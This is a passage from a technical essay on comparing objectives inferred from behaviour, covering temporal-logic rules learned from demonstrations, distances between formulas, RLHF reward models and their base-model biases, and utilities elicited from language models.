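Some bargaining rules don't need a common unit. John Nash's solution picks the outcome with the largest product of the two people's gains over a fallback, which is what happens if they don't agree. Doubling one driver's utilities doubles every product, so the choice stays the same. If the fallback is D and the drivers can decide each week by a weighted coin toss, Nash's solution gives A a chance of about 47% and B about 53%. But if the drivers keep their present rota, C, until they agree on another, driver 2 already has the most he can get. He will accept only B, which gives driver 1 almost nothing.

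The result therefore depends on the fallback, which isn't in the record of each driver's choices, and favours whoever has less to lose if talks fail. People disagree about whether that is fair. A researcher doesn't need a common scale to report that the drivers' objectives are 0.88 apart, but generally can't work out a fair compromise from the same data.

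## Comparing logical rules inferred from demonstrations

Some objectives are either met or not, so they have no strength to compare. For example, a taxi driver may have to collect a parcel before she returns to the depot. A formula of temporal logic, also called a specification, can express this kind of requirement. According to *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), the two main ways to obtain specifications are to have people write them or to have an algorithm learn them from examples of good and sometimes bad behaviour. Comparing formulas learned from two drivers raises the same questions as comparing two reward functions, and some of the answers are simpler.

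### What a formula can express

Linear temporal logic (LTL) treats a course of events as a series of steps. At each step some basic statements are true, such as "she is in the village", and the rest are false. Four operators relate these statements to time:

| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G p (always) | p holds now and at every later step | She is never on the toll road |
| F p (eventually) | p holds now or at some later step | She reaches the depot |
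| X p (next) | p holds at the next step | She is in the village one step from now |
| p U q (until) | q holds at some point, and p holds until then | She stays away from the depot until she has the parcel |

"And", "or", "not" and "if" combine simple rules into longer formulas. According to *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021), three patterns are enough to describe many tasks with several parts: something always holds, each part eventually gets done, and some parts come before others.

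Signal temporal logic (STL) applies the same operators to measured quantities and adds time limits, as in "the speed stays between 20 and 40 km/h for the next 20 seconds". It also scores each signal against a formula. A signal with a positive score satisfies the formula, and one with a negative score violates it. For a single threshold, the score is the margin by which the signal meets it. "Always" takes the worst margin over time, and "eventually" takes the best. Suppose 1 stands for 100 km/h. A car that stays at 0.3 scores 0.1 on "always between 0.2 and 0.4". A car that accelerates steadily from 0 to 1 scores −0.6 on the same formula, because it ends 0.6 above the upper limit, but it scores 0.1 on "eventually between 0.2 and 0.4".

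### Learning a formula

Every course of events satisfies the formula "true", so the formula fits any set of demonstrations and, like the zero reward, gives no information about the demonstrator. Examples of bad behaviour would rule it out, but Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) point out in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* that asking for them can be unsafe, since a demonstrator would have to spill the drink or crash the robot arm. A method that learns only from good examples needs some other criterion for choosing an informative formula.

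Kasenberg and Scheutz proposed a method for inferring logical rules from demonstrations in 2017, which they call norm inference. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) summarise it in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*. The method favours formulas that the demonstrator violates much less than someone acting at random would. It measures violation by the smallest number of steps that we would have to delete for the rest to satisfy the formula, with later steps discounted. Suppose a driver always takes the toll road, and the rule is "never be in the village". Her violation is 0. A driver who tosses a coin at the junction passes through the village half the time, one step into the trip, so with a discount factor of 0.9 her expected violation is 0.45. The rule's score is the difference, 0 − 0.45 = −0.45, and lower is better. The formula "true" scores 0, because nobody can violate it. The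 search uses genetic programming and also favours short formulas.

"Eventually reach the depot" also scores 0, because both roads lead there. Reaching the depot may be what the driver cares about most, but the method can't detect a goal that random behaviour achieves just as often.

Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, look for a formula that permits as little as possible beyond the demonstrations, so they don't need a model of random behaviour. This alone would produce a rule that permits only the recorded trips, so they also limit the formula's size. Chou and colleagues instead assume that the demonstrator approximately minimises a cost, such as distance, while obeying the formula. A detour is then evidence of a rule that forbids the shorter way, because she would otherwise have taken it.

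In a more recent method, described in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026), a teacher first labels a few sequences of events as acceptable or unacceptable. A program lists every formula up to a certain size that fits the labels. It then picks two formulas that classify some sequence differently, and the teacher labels that sequence, which eliminates at least one of the two. For example, suppose a robot has to pick up objects and deliver them. One candidate formula requires a delivery at some point after every pickup, and another also forbids a second pickup before the delivery. If the teacher rejects the sequence "pickup, pickup, delivery", the program eliminates the first candidate.

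Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 target formulas. When it compared its current guess with every remaining alternative, it identified all 36, even with as many as 5.1 million candidates. After the ten initial labels, it needed an average of 6.2 questions when any sequence of events was allowed and 2.5 in simulated environments that restricted what could happen. The teacher was a program that knew the target and never made a mistake, whereas a person's answers would be less reliable. The search was also given the target's size to within one symbol.

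Errors in recorded demonstrations can lead a method to learn the wrong rule. In *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) generated data from the rule "whenever the room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning is on at the next step" and altered some of the entries. In three of four tests, their method, designed to allow for such errors, learned "whenever the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied". A hot, occupied room where the air conditioning never comes on satisfies this rule but violates the true one. Fahim and colleagues describe the learned rules as closer to the truth than those of an older method, which is plausible, but judging closeness by eye is unreliable. They name a formal distance between formulas as future work.

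### The consent study

Kasenberg and colleagues wanted to show that inverse reinforcement learning cannot learn some rules. They simulated a robot that looks after an ill person and should give care if and only if the person currently wants it. At each step, there is a 10% chance that the person signals consent and a 10% chance that they withdraw it, and the latest signal stands until the next one. The robot has two actions, care and no care. The six possible states record whether the robot gave care at the previous step and which signal, if any, has just occurred, but not what the person currently wants.

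Write c for "the robot has just given care", g for a signal that gives consent and w for one that withdraws it. The rule is

G( (g → ((X c) U w)) ∧ (w → ((¬X c) U g)) )

In words, once the person consents, the robot gives care at every step until they withdraw consent, and it then gives none until they consent again.

In each of 500 trials, a planner that knew the rule demonstrated it in 30 runs of 30 steps. From these runs, a standard IRL program inferred a reward function with one weight for each of the six states. The resulting policy then acted for another 30 runs. In every trial, it chose the wrong action in 30% to 70% of the steps, which is no better than guessing. Kasenberg and colleagues say this is because the right action depends on the history. In a step without a signal, the robot has to remember which signal came last, but a policy that maximises an ordinary reward function depends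 only on the current state.

I don't think the experiment shows quite this, because the state holds a form of memory, the robot's last action. A robot that has followed the rule so far can repeat that action until the next signal. This policy depends only on the current state and never breaks the rule. An ordinary reward function can also produce it, by giving 1 for care after consent, for no care after a withdrawal, and for repeating the last action when there is no signal. The IRL program couldn't find this reward function because its rewards depended on states alone. The robot's action affects only whether the next state records care, and the signals arrive at random whatever it does. Any reward for states alone therefore makes the same action best in every state, and a robot that always gives care, or never does, will be wrong about half the time.

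The broader argument still holds in a different form. The reward function above reproduces the demonstrations but expresses a different objective, and the difference appears only after an error. Suppose the robot once gives care by mistake after consent has been withdrawn. If it maximises this reward function, it will keep giving unwanted care until the next signal, for about five steps in all on average, and will earn full reward for every step after the first. If the state didn't record the last action, the robot couldn't even reproduce the demonstrated behaviour. It would have to guess on the four steps in five that bring no signal, so it would be wrong about 40% of the time.

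One objection is that the designers could add the person's current wish to the state, and an ordinary reward function would then work. Kasenberg and colleagues accept this for the example, but reply that doing so in general requires one of three things.

- The designers know in advance which facts about the past will matter. This is almost the same as knowing the rule, so there would be little left to learn.
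- The state contains the whole history. Then the agent is never in the same state twice, and the number of states grows without limit.
- The system works out what to remember as it learns. Kasenberg and colleagues say that norm inference does exactly this.

The third translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads events one by one and keeps track of the part of the past that matters. For the consent rule, that is mainly whether care is currently wanted. The agent then plans in a larger decision process whose states combine the environment's state with the automaton's. Kasenberg and colleagues concede that other methods, such as a recurrent neural network, could also learn what to remember, though the result would be harder to interpret.

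They also acknowledge that someone has to supply the basic statements, such as "consent given". IRL similarly depends on features. They didn't run norm inference on the consent task, which is a more serious problem for the comparison. They argue that norm inference could find the rule in principle, but that searching for such a complex formula would take a long time.

One experiment applied norm inference to demonstrators that had no rule. In each of 50 trials, an agent on a four-by-four grid maximised random rewards, and norm inference searched for formulas that described its behaviour. In many of the trials, a planner that followed an inferred formula earned about as much reward as the demonstrator. A formula can therefore usefully describe a demonstrator that isn't following one, and a successful fit is no evidence that the demonstrator has a rule in mind.

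### When two formulas are the same rule

Two formulas express the same rule if exactly the same courses of events satisfy both. For example, "always between 0.2 and 0.4" is the same rule as "always between 0.2 and 0.4, and at some time between 0.2 and 0.44", because the first condition implies the second. Formulas can be compared without first removing scaling or shaping. A program can check exactly whether two LTL formulas are equivalent, although this can take very long for large formulas.

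As with rewards, whether two formulas are equivalent depends on the environment. Roy and Huang call two formulas equivalent relative to an environment if they agree on every course of events that can happen there. For a driver who can go home by the toll road or the back road, "never take the toll road" and "pass through the village before reaching the depot" are equivalent. If a coast road opens, she can take it and satisfy the first rule while violating the second. Demonstrations from before it opened can't show which of the two rules she was following.

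### How far apart two formulas are

In *Metrics for Signal Temporal Logic Formulae*, Madsen, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2018) propose two distances between rules about measured signals. Both compare the sets of signals that the rules permit. They are pseudometrics on formulas, because two different formulas for the same rule have a distance of zero.

The first is the Pompeiu-Hausdorff distance, which measures how far we must enlarge one set of permitted signals for it to contain the other. The distance between two signals is the largest difference between them at any time. For example, we can compare the rules "always between 0.2 and 0.4" and "always between 0.2 and 0.44" over steps 0 to 20.

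1. Every signal that satisfies the narrower rule also satisfies the wider one. The directed distance from the narrower to the wider is therefore 0.
2. A signal that satisfies the wider rule may reach 0.44. The nearest signal that the narrower rule permits stays at 0.4 at that moment, so the directed distance from the wider to the narrower is 0.04.
3. The Pompeiu-Hausdorff distance is the larger of the two, 0.04.

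If 1 stands for 100 km/h, the rules are 4 km/h apart. The directed distance in the first step is zero, which means that one rule implies the other, so a driver who follows the narrower rule cannot break the wider one.

The second distance, the symmetric difference, measures how much of the two sets does not overlap. Madsen and colleagues define it as a volume in a space with one dimension for each time step, but the values they report are areas on a graph of the signal against time. Here the permitted bands differ by a strip 0.04 high along the whole graph, so the distance is again 0.04. The volume would be useless as a measure because a signal with 21 values drawn at random between 0 and 1 has less than one chance in a trillion of satisfying one of these rules and violating the other.

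The two distances can also differ greatly. Suppose a third rule requires the signal to stay between 0.2 and 0.4 up to step 10 and between 0.2 and 0.44 from step 12, with no requirement in between. The signal can rise to 1 in the gap, so the Pompeiu-Hausdorff distance from the first rule is 0.6. Madsen and colleagues give a symmetric difference of only 0.036, but they calculate it as if the third rule allowed no values in the gap. If the rule allows any value there, as the formula implies, I get 0.096, which is still small because the gap is short.

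Each distance misses some differences between rules. The Pompeiu-Hausdorff distance depends only on the worst moment. For example, it is 0.6 between "always between 0.2 and 0.4" and "at some time between 0.2 and 0.4", and also 0.6 between "always between 0.2 and 0.4" and no rule. The area-based distance can miss a difference completely when a rule contains an "or". "Always slow or always fast" and "at every moment either slow or fast" cover the same area, but only the second lets a driver switch between slow and fast.

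Madsen and colleagues also state that a signal that satisfies a rule with a margin of at least ε satisfies every rule within a Pompeiu-Hausdorff distance of ε. This holds for rules that only keep a signal within fixed bounds, but not in general. For example, the rule "stay between 0 and 100 km/h" is 5 km/h away from the same rule with speeds between 45 and 55 km/h also forbidden. A car at a steady 50 km/h satisfies the first rule with a margin of 50 km/h but violates the second.

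They applied the distances to two genetic circuits built in bacteria. The designers wanted a circuit that could keep its output low and could also raise it to a high level. The first circuit always produced a low output, while the second could do both. A simple check of how often each circuit satisfied "low or high" would favour the first, which satisfied it every time, over the second, which satisfied it 83% of the time. Comparing the desired area with the area of a formula learned from each circuit's output favoured the second, with a distance of 0.304 compared with 0.636 for the first.

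*A Metric for Linear Temporal Logic* (2018) develops a distance for LTL that resembles the symmetric difference, and *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (2026) compares how strongly the same signals satisfy each formula. Roy and Huang measure the share of test cases on which two formulas disagree. This is easy to compute and understand but, like a coverage distribution for rewards, it misses any difference that the chosen cases don't reveal.

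### Differences that come from the method

Researchers often fix a template such as "always between a and b" and infer only the numbers. *Video2STL* (2026) describes this approach for expert demonstrations. Suppose we fit the narrowest range that contains all the recorded speeds. One driver never exceeded 40 km/h in 10 recorded trips, and another reached 44 km/h once in 100. The inferred rules are 0.04 apart and the first implies the second, so the first driver looks stricter. But the two drivers may have identical habits, because recording more trips can widen the range and never narrow it. As with rewards, a fair comparison needs records of equal length and a baseline from separate recordings of the same driver.

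The learning algorithm's settings also matter. Madsen and colleagues generated signals from a known rule and learned formulas from them using grids of different fineness. Refining the grid at first brought the learned formula closer to the true one in Pompeiu-Hausdorff distance, but further refinement moved it away as the formula began to overfit the data.

### What logic adds and what it lacks

The main advantage of logical rules is that a person can read the difference between them. Two formulas might differ only in a clause about picking up a second object before delivering the first, whereas two reward functions at a distance of 0.3 might differ in any of hundreds of numbers. A program can also produce a course of events that one rule permits and the other forbids, and show it to both demonstrators. One rule can imply another, a relation with no simple counterpart among reward functions.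 Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) stress in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* that rules also combine predictably. Joining two formulas with "and" gives a rule that requires both, whereas adding two reward functions lets a gain on one make up for a loss on the other.

Readable formulas can still mislead. The consent rule uses an "until" that requires the second event to happen eventually. Taken literally, the rule is violated if a person consents once and never withdraws consent, however well the robot behaves. This didn't matter in the simulation, where the next signal always comes eventually, but it would matter to anyone comparing the formula with one learned elsewhere.

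A logical formula has no way to weigh one thing against another. Driving above the speed limit for one second violates "always below 50" just as doing so for a whole day does. A driver who never takes the toll road may be following a rule or may find it too expensive, and her record fits both explanations. If the back road floods, she would wait at the junction under the first explanation and pay the toll under the second. Someone who learns a rule from one driver and a reward function from another may therefore report a difference between the drivers that comes entirely from the choice of method.

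Several researchers combine logical rules with numbers outside the logic that determine the trade-offs. Chou and colleagues put the requirements into a formula and the trade-offs into a cost function, and learn both together. Kasenberg and colleagues' violation cost makes a long violation worse than a short one. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2020), in *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications*, let a person add a rule to a demonstration, such as not tipping a cup until it is close to the bowl. They do this because some rules are easy to state but would take a huge number of examples to convey. A numerical weight determines how far the robot departs from the demonstration to satisfy the rule.

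### Can we compare a formula with a reward function?

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied which tasks a reward function defined on single steps can express. They defined a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of trajectories. For each definition, they proved that some tasks in some environments have no suitable reward function. They also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists.

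For example, suppose a driver chooses between a toll road and a back road on the way out in the morning and again on the way back in the evening, and the evening state doesn't record her morning choice. Her firm accepts any plan with at most one toll and regards all three such plans as equally good. If a plan with no tolls and a plan with only a morning toll have the same total reward, the morning toll must make no difference to the total. By the same reasoning, neither does the evening toll. A plan with two tolls must then have the same total reward as the others, although the firm forbids it. Abel and colleagues note that the problem disappears in a case like this if the acceptable plans need only be better than the forbidden one, since a small penalty for each toll achieves that.

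The driver who likes variety, and wants exactly one toll a day, is a harder case. Her two good plans together contain every choice once, and so do her two bad plans, so both pairs have the same total reward. No rewards can therefore make both good plans better than both bad ones, but a short logical formula can express her rule.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines three further classes of task: those with several objectives, those that involve attitudes to risk, and those that depend on what could happen as well as what does. "Always be able to get back to the start" belongs to the last class. Linear temporal logic can't express it either, because a single course of events doesn't show what else was possible. So neither language can express everything the other can, and comparing them requires something they have in common.

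We can treat the formula as a reward for the whole history, worth 1 if the history satisfies it and 0 if not. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues define specifications this way, and *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) uses the definition to infer formulas with the corrected maximum-entropy model. If an automaton records the relevant history, the reward can again depend on single steps. A reward machine is such an automaton that also outputs rewards as it changes state, and *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) applies the idea to measured signals. Once both objectives assign a number to every history in the same environment, we can measure a distance between the objectives.

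Suppose the back road, the toll road and the coast road are worth −3.8, −5 and −6 to a driver, and she always takes the back road. The rule "never take the toll road" gives the three roads 1, 0 and 1, and "pass through the village" gives them 1, 0 and 0. With equal weight on each road, the Pearson distance from her reward function is 0.69 for the first rule and 0.23 for the second. Her demonstrations satisfy both rules, so a method could return either one, and her rule could look almost unrelated to her reward function or fairly close to it.

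## Comparing neural reward models by their scores and their internal features

Developers of language models also infer objectives from human behaviour, usually with a reward model, a neural network that scores an answer to a prompt. They train it to predict which of two answers a person will prefer, then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the terms used so far, the prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action, after which the episode ends. But a reward model can have billions of weights and has no readable table of rewards, so to compare two of them, researchers have to look at their scores for chosen answers or at what happens inside the networks.

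### Learning from choices and from demonstrations

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model of choice, which Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, state as follows. If r(x, a) is the score of answer a to prompt x, a person prefers a to b with probability

σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

In the Boltzmann model with two actions and α = 1, an answer that scores 1 point more than its rival is chosen 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 points more is chosen 88% of the time. The training loss for each recorded choice is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer leads by 1 point and 1.31 if it trails by 1 point, so training pushes up the scores of answers that people chose.

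Demonstrations contain only good answers, so a method that learns from them needs something to compare them with. In *Inverse-RLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) trained a classifier to distinguish a language model's answers after fine-tuning on demonstrations from its answers before, and used the classifier's output as the reward. The demonstrations came from GPT-4, so a classifier that used them as its good examples might have learned to recognise GPT-4's style rather than the quality of its answers.

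Zeng and colleagues do use the demonstrations directly, treating each one as the preferred answer and the language model's own answer to the same prompt as the rejected one. They train a reward model on these pairs, train the language model on the reward, collect its new answers and repeat. After two rounds on a public set of dialogues, they tested the reward model on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one is known to be better. The table gives the percentage of pairs the reward model ranked correctly in each category.

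| | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 37.3 | 50.1 | 62.2 | 74.1 | 55.9 |
| After two rounds | 79.6 | 62.7 | 48.9 | 87.9 | 69.8 |

The average rose by 14 points, but accuracy on safety fell to about the level of guessing. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, warn that demonstrations alone can't convey precise preferences, especially in safety tasks, which need an exact line between permitted and forbidden. The drop in safety accuracy is consistent with this warning, but it comes from a single dataset.

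Rewards learned in this way also depend on the model that supplies the rejected answers. With unlimited data, the best possible classifier scores an answer by the logarithm of the ratio of the demonstrator's probability of giving it to the model's. Suppose a demonstrator is polite 90% of the time. If the model is also polite 90% of the time, polite and impolite answers both score 0. If the model is polite 30% of the time, a polite answer scores 1.1 and an impolite one −1.9, even though the demonstrator's objective is the same. A researcher comparing two demonstrators should therefore use the same model for both, and should not keep refitting the reward until the model matches each demonstrator, because little then separates the model's answers from the demonstrator's.

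### An arbitrary constant for each prompt

The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. If we added 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt and subtracted 3 from the score of every answer to another, the reward model would predict the same choices. Training on choices therefore leaves an arbitrary constant in the scores for each prompt.

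These constants don't affect the language model either. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, write the result of training it on a reward as

π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

where π_base(y | x) is the probability of answer y before training, β determines how strongly the reward changes it, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding c to the score of every answer multiplies each numerator by exp(βc). It multiplies Z(x) by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. The constant is a simple form of potential shaping, in which the prompt has a potential of −c and the end of the episode has 0.

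Ignoring these constants can turn complete disagreement into apparent agreement. Suppose two reward models score two answers to each of two prompts:

| | Prompt 1, answer A | Prompt 1, answer B | Prompt 2, answer A | Prompt 2, answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 1 | 2 | 11 | 12 |
| Model Y | 2 | 1 | 12 | 11 |

The correlation between the two rows is 0.98, which gives a Pearson distance of 0.10. Yet on both prompts, model X scores answer B higher and model Y scores answer A higher. The correlation is high because both models score answers to prompt 2 about 10 points higher, which doesn't affect the choice between answers to the same prompt. If we subtract each model's average score for each prompt, X's scores become −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, and Y's are the same numbers with the signs reversed. The correlation is then −1 and the distance is 1.

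Conversely, a model with scores of 11, 12, 1 and 2 predicts the same choices as model X, but their pooled correlation is −0.98. Any comparison must therefore first centre the scores within each prompt, using averages over the same answers for both models. This centring is the simplest case of the canonicalisation used in EPIC and STARC.

As with the taxi drivers, people's choices don't determine the scale of the scores unless we know how consistent those choices are. A reward model trained on the choices of hurried crowdworkers will have smaller gaps between the scores of different answers than one trained on the choices of careful experts, even if both groups want the same thing.

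Dividing each model's centred scores by their standard deviation removes this difference in scale. Each model's divisor should be the same for all prompts, because rescaling each prompt separately would make a gap of 0.01 between two nearly equal answers count as much as a gap of 5 between a helpful answer and a dangerous one. The comparison can still go wrong if people's consistency varies between prompts, for example because they judge jokes less consistently than arithmetic.

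### Recovering the goal a language model was trained on

If training rewarded a language model for certain answers, IRL might recover that reward from the model's behaviour. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tested this on a known reward in *Insights from the Inverse*. They trained two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic text. They then paired non-toxic outputs from the trained models with toxic outputs from before this training, and looked for a reward that scores the non-toxic ones higher.

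The abstract reports up to 85% accuracy in predicting human preferences. In the experiments, accuracy means how often the recovered reward correctly classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic, in a test set with 250 of each. It was 84.2% for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger one. Both recovered rewards were slightly more accurate than the reward used in training. The extra accuracy would be useful in a toxicity filter, but it also shows that the method didn't recover the original reward exactly, since an exact copy would make the same mistakes. The researchers also gave the method labels showing which outputs were toxic, and this was a large part of what it was meant to infer.

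Joselowitz and colleagues then trained new language models on the recovered rewards. For the smaller model, the probability of toxic output on a standard set of prompts fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the original reward. For the larger model, it fell from 23.7% to 22.3%, compared with 22.2% under the original. Neither reward changed the larger model's behaviour much, so the similar results there are only weak evidence that the two rewards agree.

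Joselowitz and colleagues also treated each of the 60 passes through the IRL training as a separate reward model. Eight of these rewards classified text about equally well but gave it different scores. Some gave high positive scores to non-toxic text, while others gave strongly negative scores to toxic text. The researchers see this as a strength, because each reward could represent a different human preference and users could choose the one that suits them. But a reward that gives 10 to non-toxic text and 0 to toxic text expresses the same objective as one that gives 0 and −10, so some of the variety may only be a difference in the constant added to every score.

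The size of a gap can mislead in the same way. The average recovered rewards for toxic and non-toxic sentences differ by 25.7 points for the larger model and 10.0 points for the smaller one. But the larger model's scores also vary more within each group, so the gaps are about 2.7 and 1.9 standard deviations.

### Ten reward models on the same answers

Giving reward models the same answers to score is an easier, more direct way to compare them. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* with ten open reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word, part of a word or a symbol) as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens in reward models built on Google's Gemma language models and about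 128,000 in those built on Meta's Llama 3.

The average score ranged from −30.4 for one model to 16.6 for another, and the variance from less than 0.001 to 12.0. Because of the free constant and scale, neither range is evidence of different preferences. Christian and colleagues therefore compared how the models ordered the tokens, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two models order every pair of tokens the same way and −1 if they order every pair the opposite way. τ was positive for all pairs of models but varied considerably.

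Two of the models produced different rankings even though the same developer had trained them on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "love", and the one built on Llama to variants of "freedom". The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based one gave them mostly to fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues think this is because such words appear disproportionately often in the unsafe answers that people reject.

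Using the whole vocabulary prevents researchers from picking convenient answers, but most tokens are answers that no language model would give. Two reward models could rank all the sensible words the same way and still have a low τ because they order fragments of code differently. Shared biases can also raise τ. In most of the models, common words scored higher than rare ones, even on a prompt that asked for the worst thing ever. Two models with this bias will have correlated rankings even if they have nothing else in common.

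A comparison also has to use more than one kind of prompt, because the scores for "the worst thing ever" were not the reverse of the scores for "the best thing ever". Many tokens scored badly on both prompts, and a few, such as "depends", scored well on both.

### The same preferences, different base models

The 2025 study suggested that reward models inherit preferences from the language models they are built on. In the follow-up, Christian and colleagues tested the same ten reward models on 54 prompts, half about good things and half about bad things. They ranked 263 words rather than the whole vocabulary. Psychologists have classified these words as related to agency, such as "success", or to communion, such as "friends". On the prompts about good things, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed on the prompts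 about bad things. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

They also affect the answers that matter most in training. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

The ten models also differ in size, developer and training data, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion, and trained both with the same settings on the same 77,000 preference pairs. The gap between the two reward models narrowed for about the first third of training, then persisted. With another dataset, it seemed to take about 100,000 pairs to offset most of the difference, and even that many didn't close the gap between either model and one built on a Qwen language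 model. Two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 preferences still differed strikingly, though their training method was designed to preserve some of the original language model's abilities.

The inferred objectives differed even though the human choices were identical, so the difference directly measures how much the method can contribute. If a researcher trained a Llama-based reward model on one country's preferences and a Gemma-based one on another's, she might conclude that the first country values freedom more, when the difference came from the base models. She should use the same base model for both countries, then repeat the comparison with a different base model.

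To trace the difference further back, Christian and colleagues compared the language models themselves. If we rearrange the formula for the trained language model, we can treat any second model as the result of training the first on the reward

r(x, y) = c(x) + (1/β) log(π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x))

Both kinds of freedom appear here, as the unknown constant c(x) and the unknown scale 1/β. Suppose the first model assigns a probability of 10% to "freedom" and 40% to "love", while the second assigns 20% to each. With β = 1, the implicit reward for "freedom" is then 1.39 higher than for "love", whatever the constant is.

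The raw formula gives extreme values to tokens that neither model would use, so Christian and colleagues multiplied each log ratio by the token's average probability in the two models, with c(x) set to 0. For the step from Gemma to Llama on the "greatest thing" prompt, "Freedom" had the highest score, and "Love" had the second lowest, after a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma and a Llama model.

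The weighting makes the scores more useful for describing where the models' answers differ, but the scores no longer behave like a reward, because adding a constant to the log ratios before multiplying would change the order of the tokens. The evidence that the difference begins before RLHF doesn't depend on these scores. Ranking agency and communion words by ordinary log probability shows the same pattern, even in the versions of the models without instruction training.

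### Utilities elicited from language models

A language model may also have preferences of its own, which need not match those of the reward model used to train it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured them by asking 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first. They then assumed that each outcome's utility varies around a mean μ with variance s², so that the probability of choosing x over y is

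F((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(s²(x) + s²(y)))

where F is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses x 84% of the time. Adding the same number to every mean doesn't change the predictions, nor does doubling all the means and standard deviations. All 500 outcomes belong to one common choice, so there is a single free constant for each language model rather than one for each prompt.

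More capable models had more consistent preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model chooses x over y, y over z and z over x. Mazeika and colleagues compared models' utilities using cosine similarity and found that the more capable two models were, the more similar their utilities tended to be. They call this convergence and suggest that overlapping training data may cause it. Multiplying a model's utilities by a positive constant doesn't change the cosine similarity, but adding a constant can. For example, utilities of 1 and 2 have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with utilities of 2 and 1, but −1 after subtracting each pair's mean.

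Less measurement noise could produce the same trend. Suppose the underlying utilities of any two models have a correlation of 0.9. If two measurements of the same weak model have a correlation of only 0.5, we should expect a correlation of about 0.45 between two different weak models. If repeated measurements of strong models have a correlation of 0.95, we should expect about 0.86 between two strong models. The measured correlation would nearly double even though the underlying correlation is the same. As with human demonstrators, we can check for this by measuring each model more than once and using the differences between its own results as a baseline.

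Convergence on 500 varied outcomes is also consistent with the lasting difference between Llama and Gemma. Most models presumably prefer a cure for a disease to a new epidemic, and many such easy choices can make their overall similarity high even if they disagree about freedom and love. Christian and colleagues found that the gap between those two words generally grew with model size. Part of this growth may come from larger models concentrating their probability on fewer answers, since the score weights each word by its probability.

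The most striking results in *Utility Engineering* are exchange rates. For each kind of good, such as lives saved in a particular country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

to the utilities of different quantities N. They report that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 lives in the United States for 1 in Japan. If the slope a is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is exp(d/a), where d is the difference between the two values of b. A rate of 10 can therefore come from a slope of 1 and a difference of 2.3, or from a slope of 0.1 and a difference of 0.23. In the second case, the model's choices hardly depend on how many lives are at stake, and a slight preference for one country turns into an enormous difference in the value of a life. The exchange rate alone doesn't show which of these is happening, even if the curve fits well. It should appear next to the slope.

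Christian and colleagues mention some disagreement about how stable the stated preferences of language models are. Mazeika and colleagues varied the wording and order of their questions, and the utilities fit the answers well, which suggests that the answers were not just random. They also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest measured utility more than 60% of the time. This suggests that the utilities carry over to less artificial choices, though far from perfectly.

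### A reward with readable features

Scores can show that two reward models differ on the answers tested, but not what the difference depends on. One solution is to build a reward from a few features that people can name. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) uses eight features: helpfulness, harmlessness, length and the shares of different topics. GPT-5.1 wrote one set of demonstrations for adults and another for children. For each audience, a classifier learned to distinguish the demonstrations from a language model's answers, using the features, their squares and their products.

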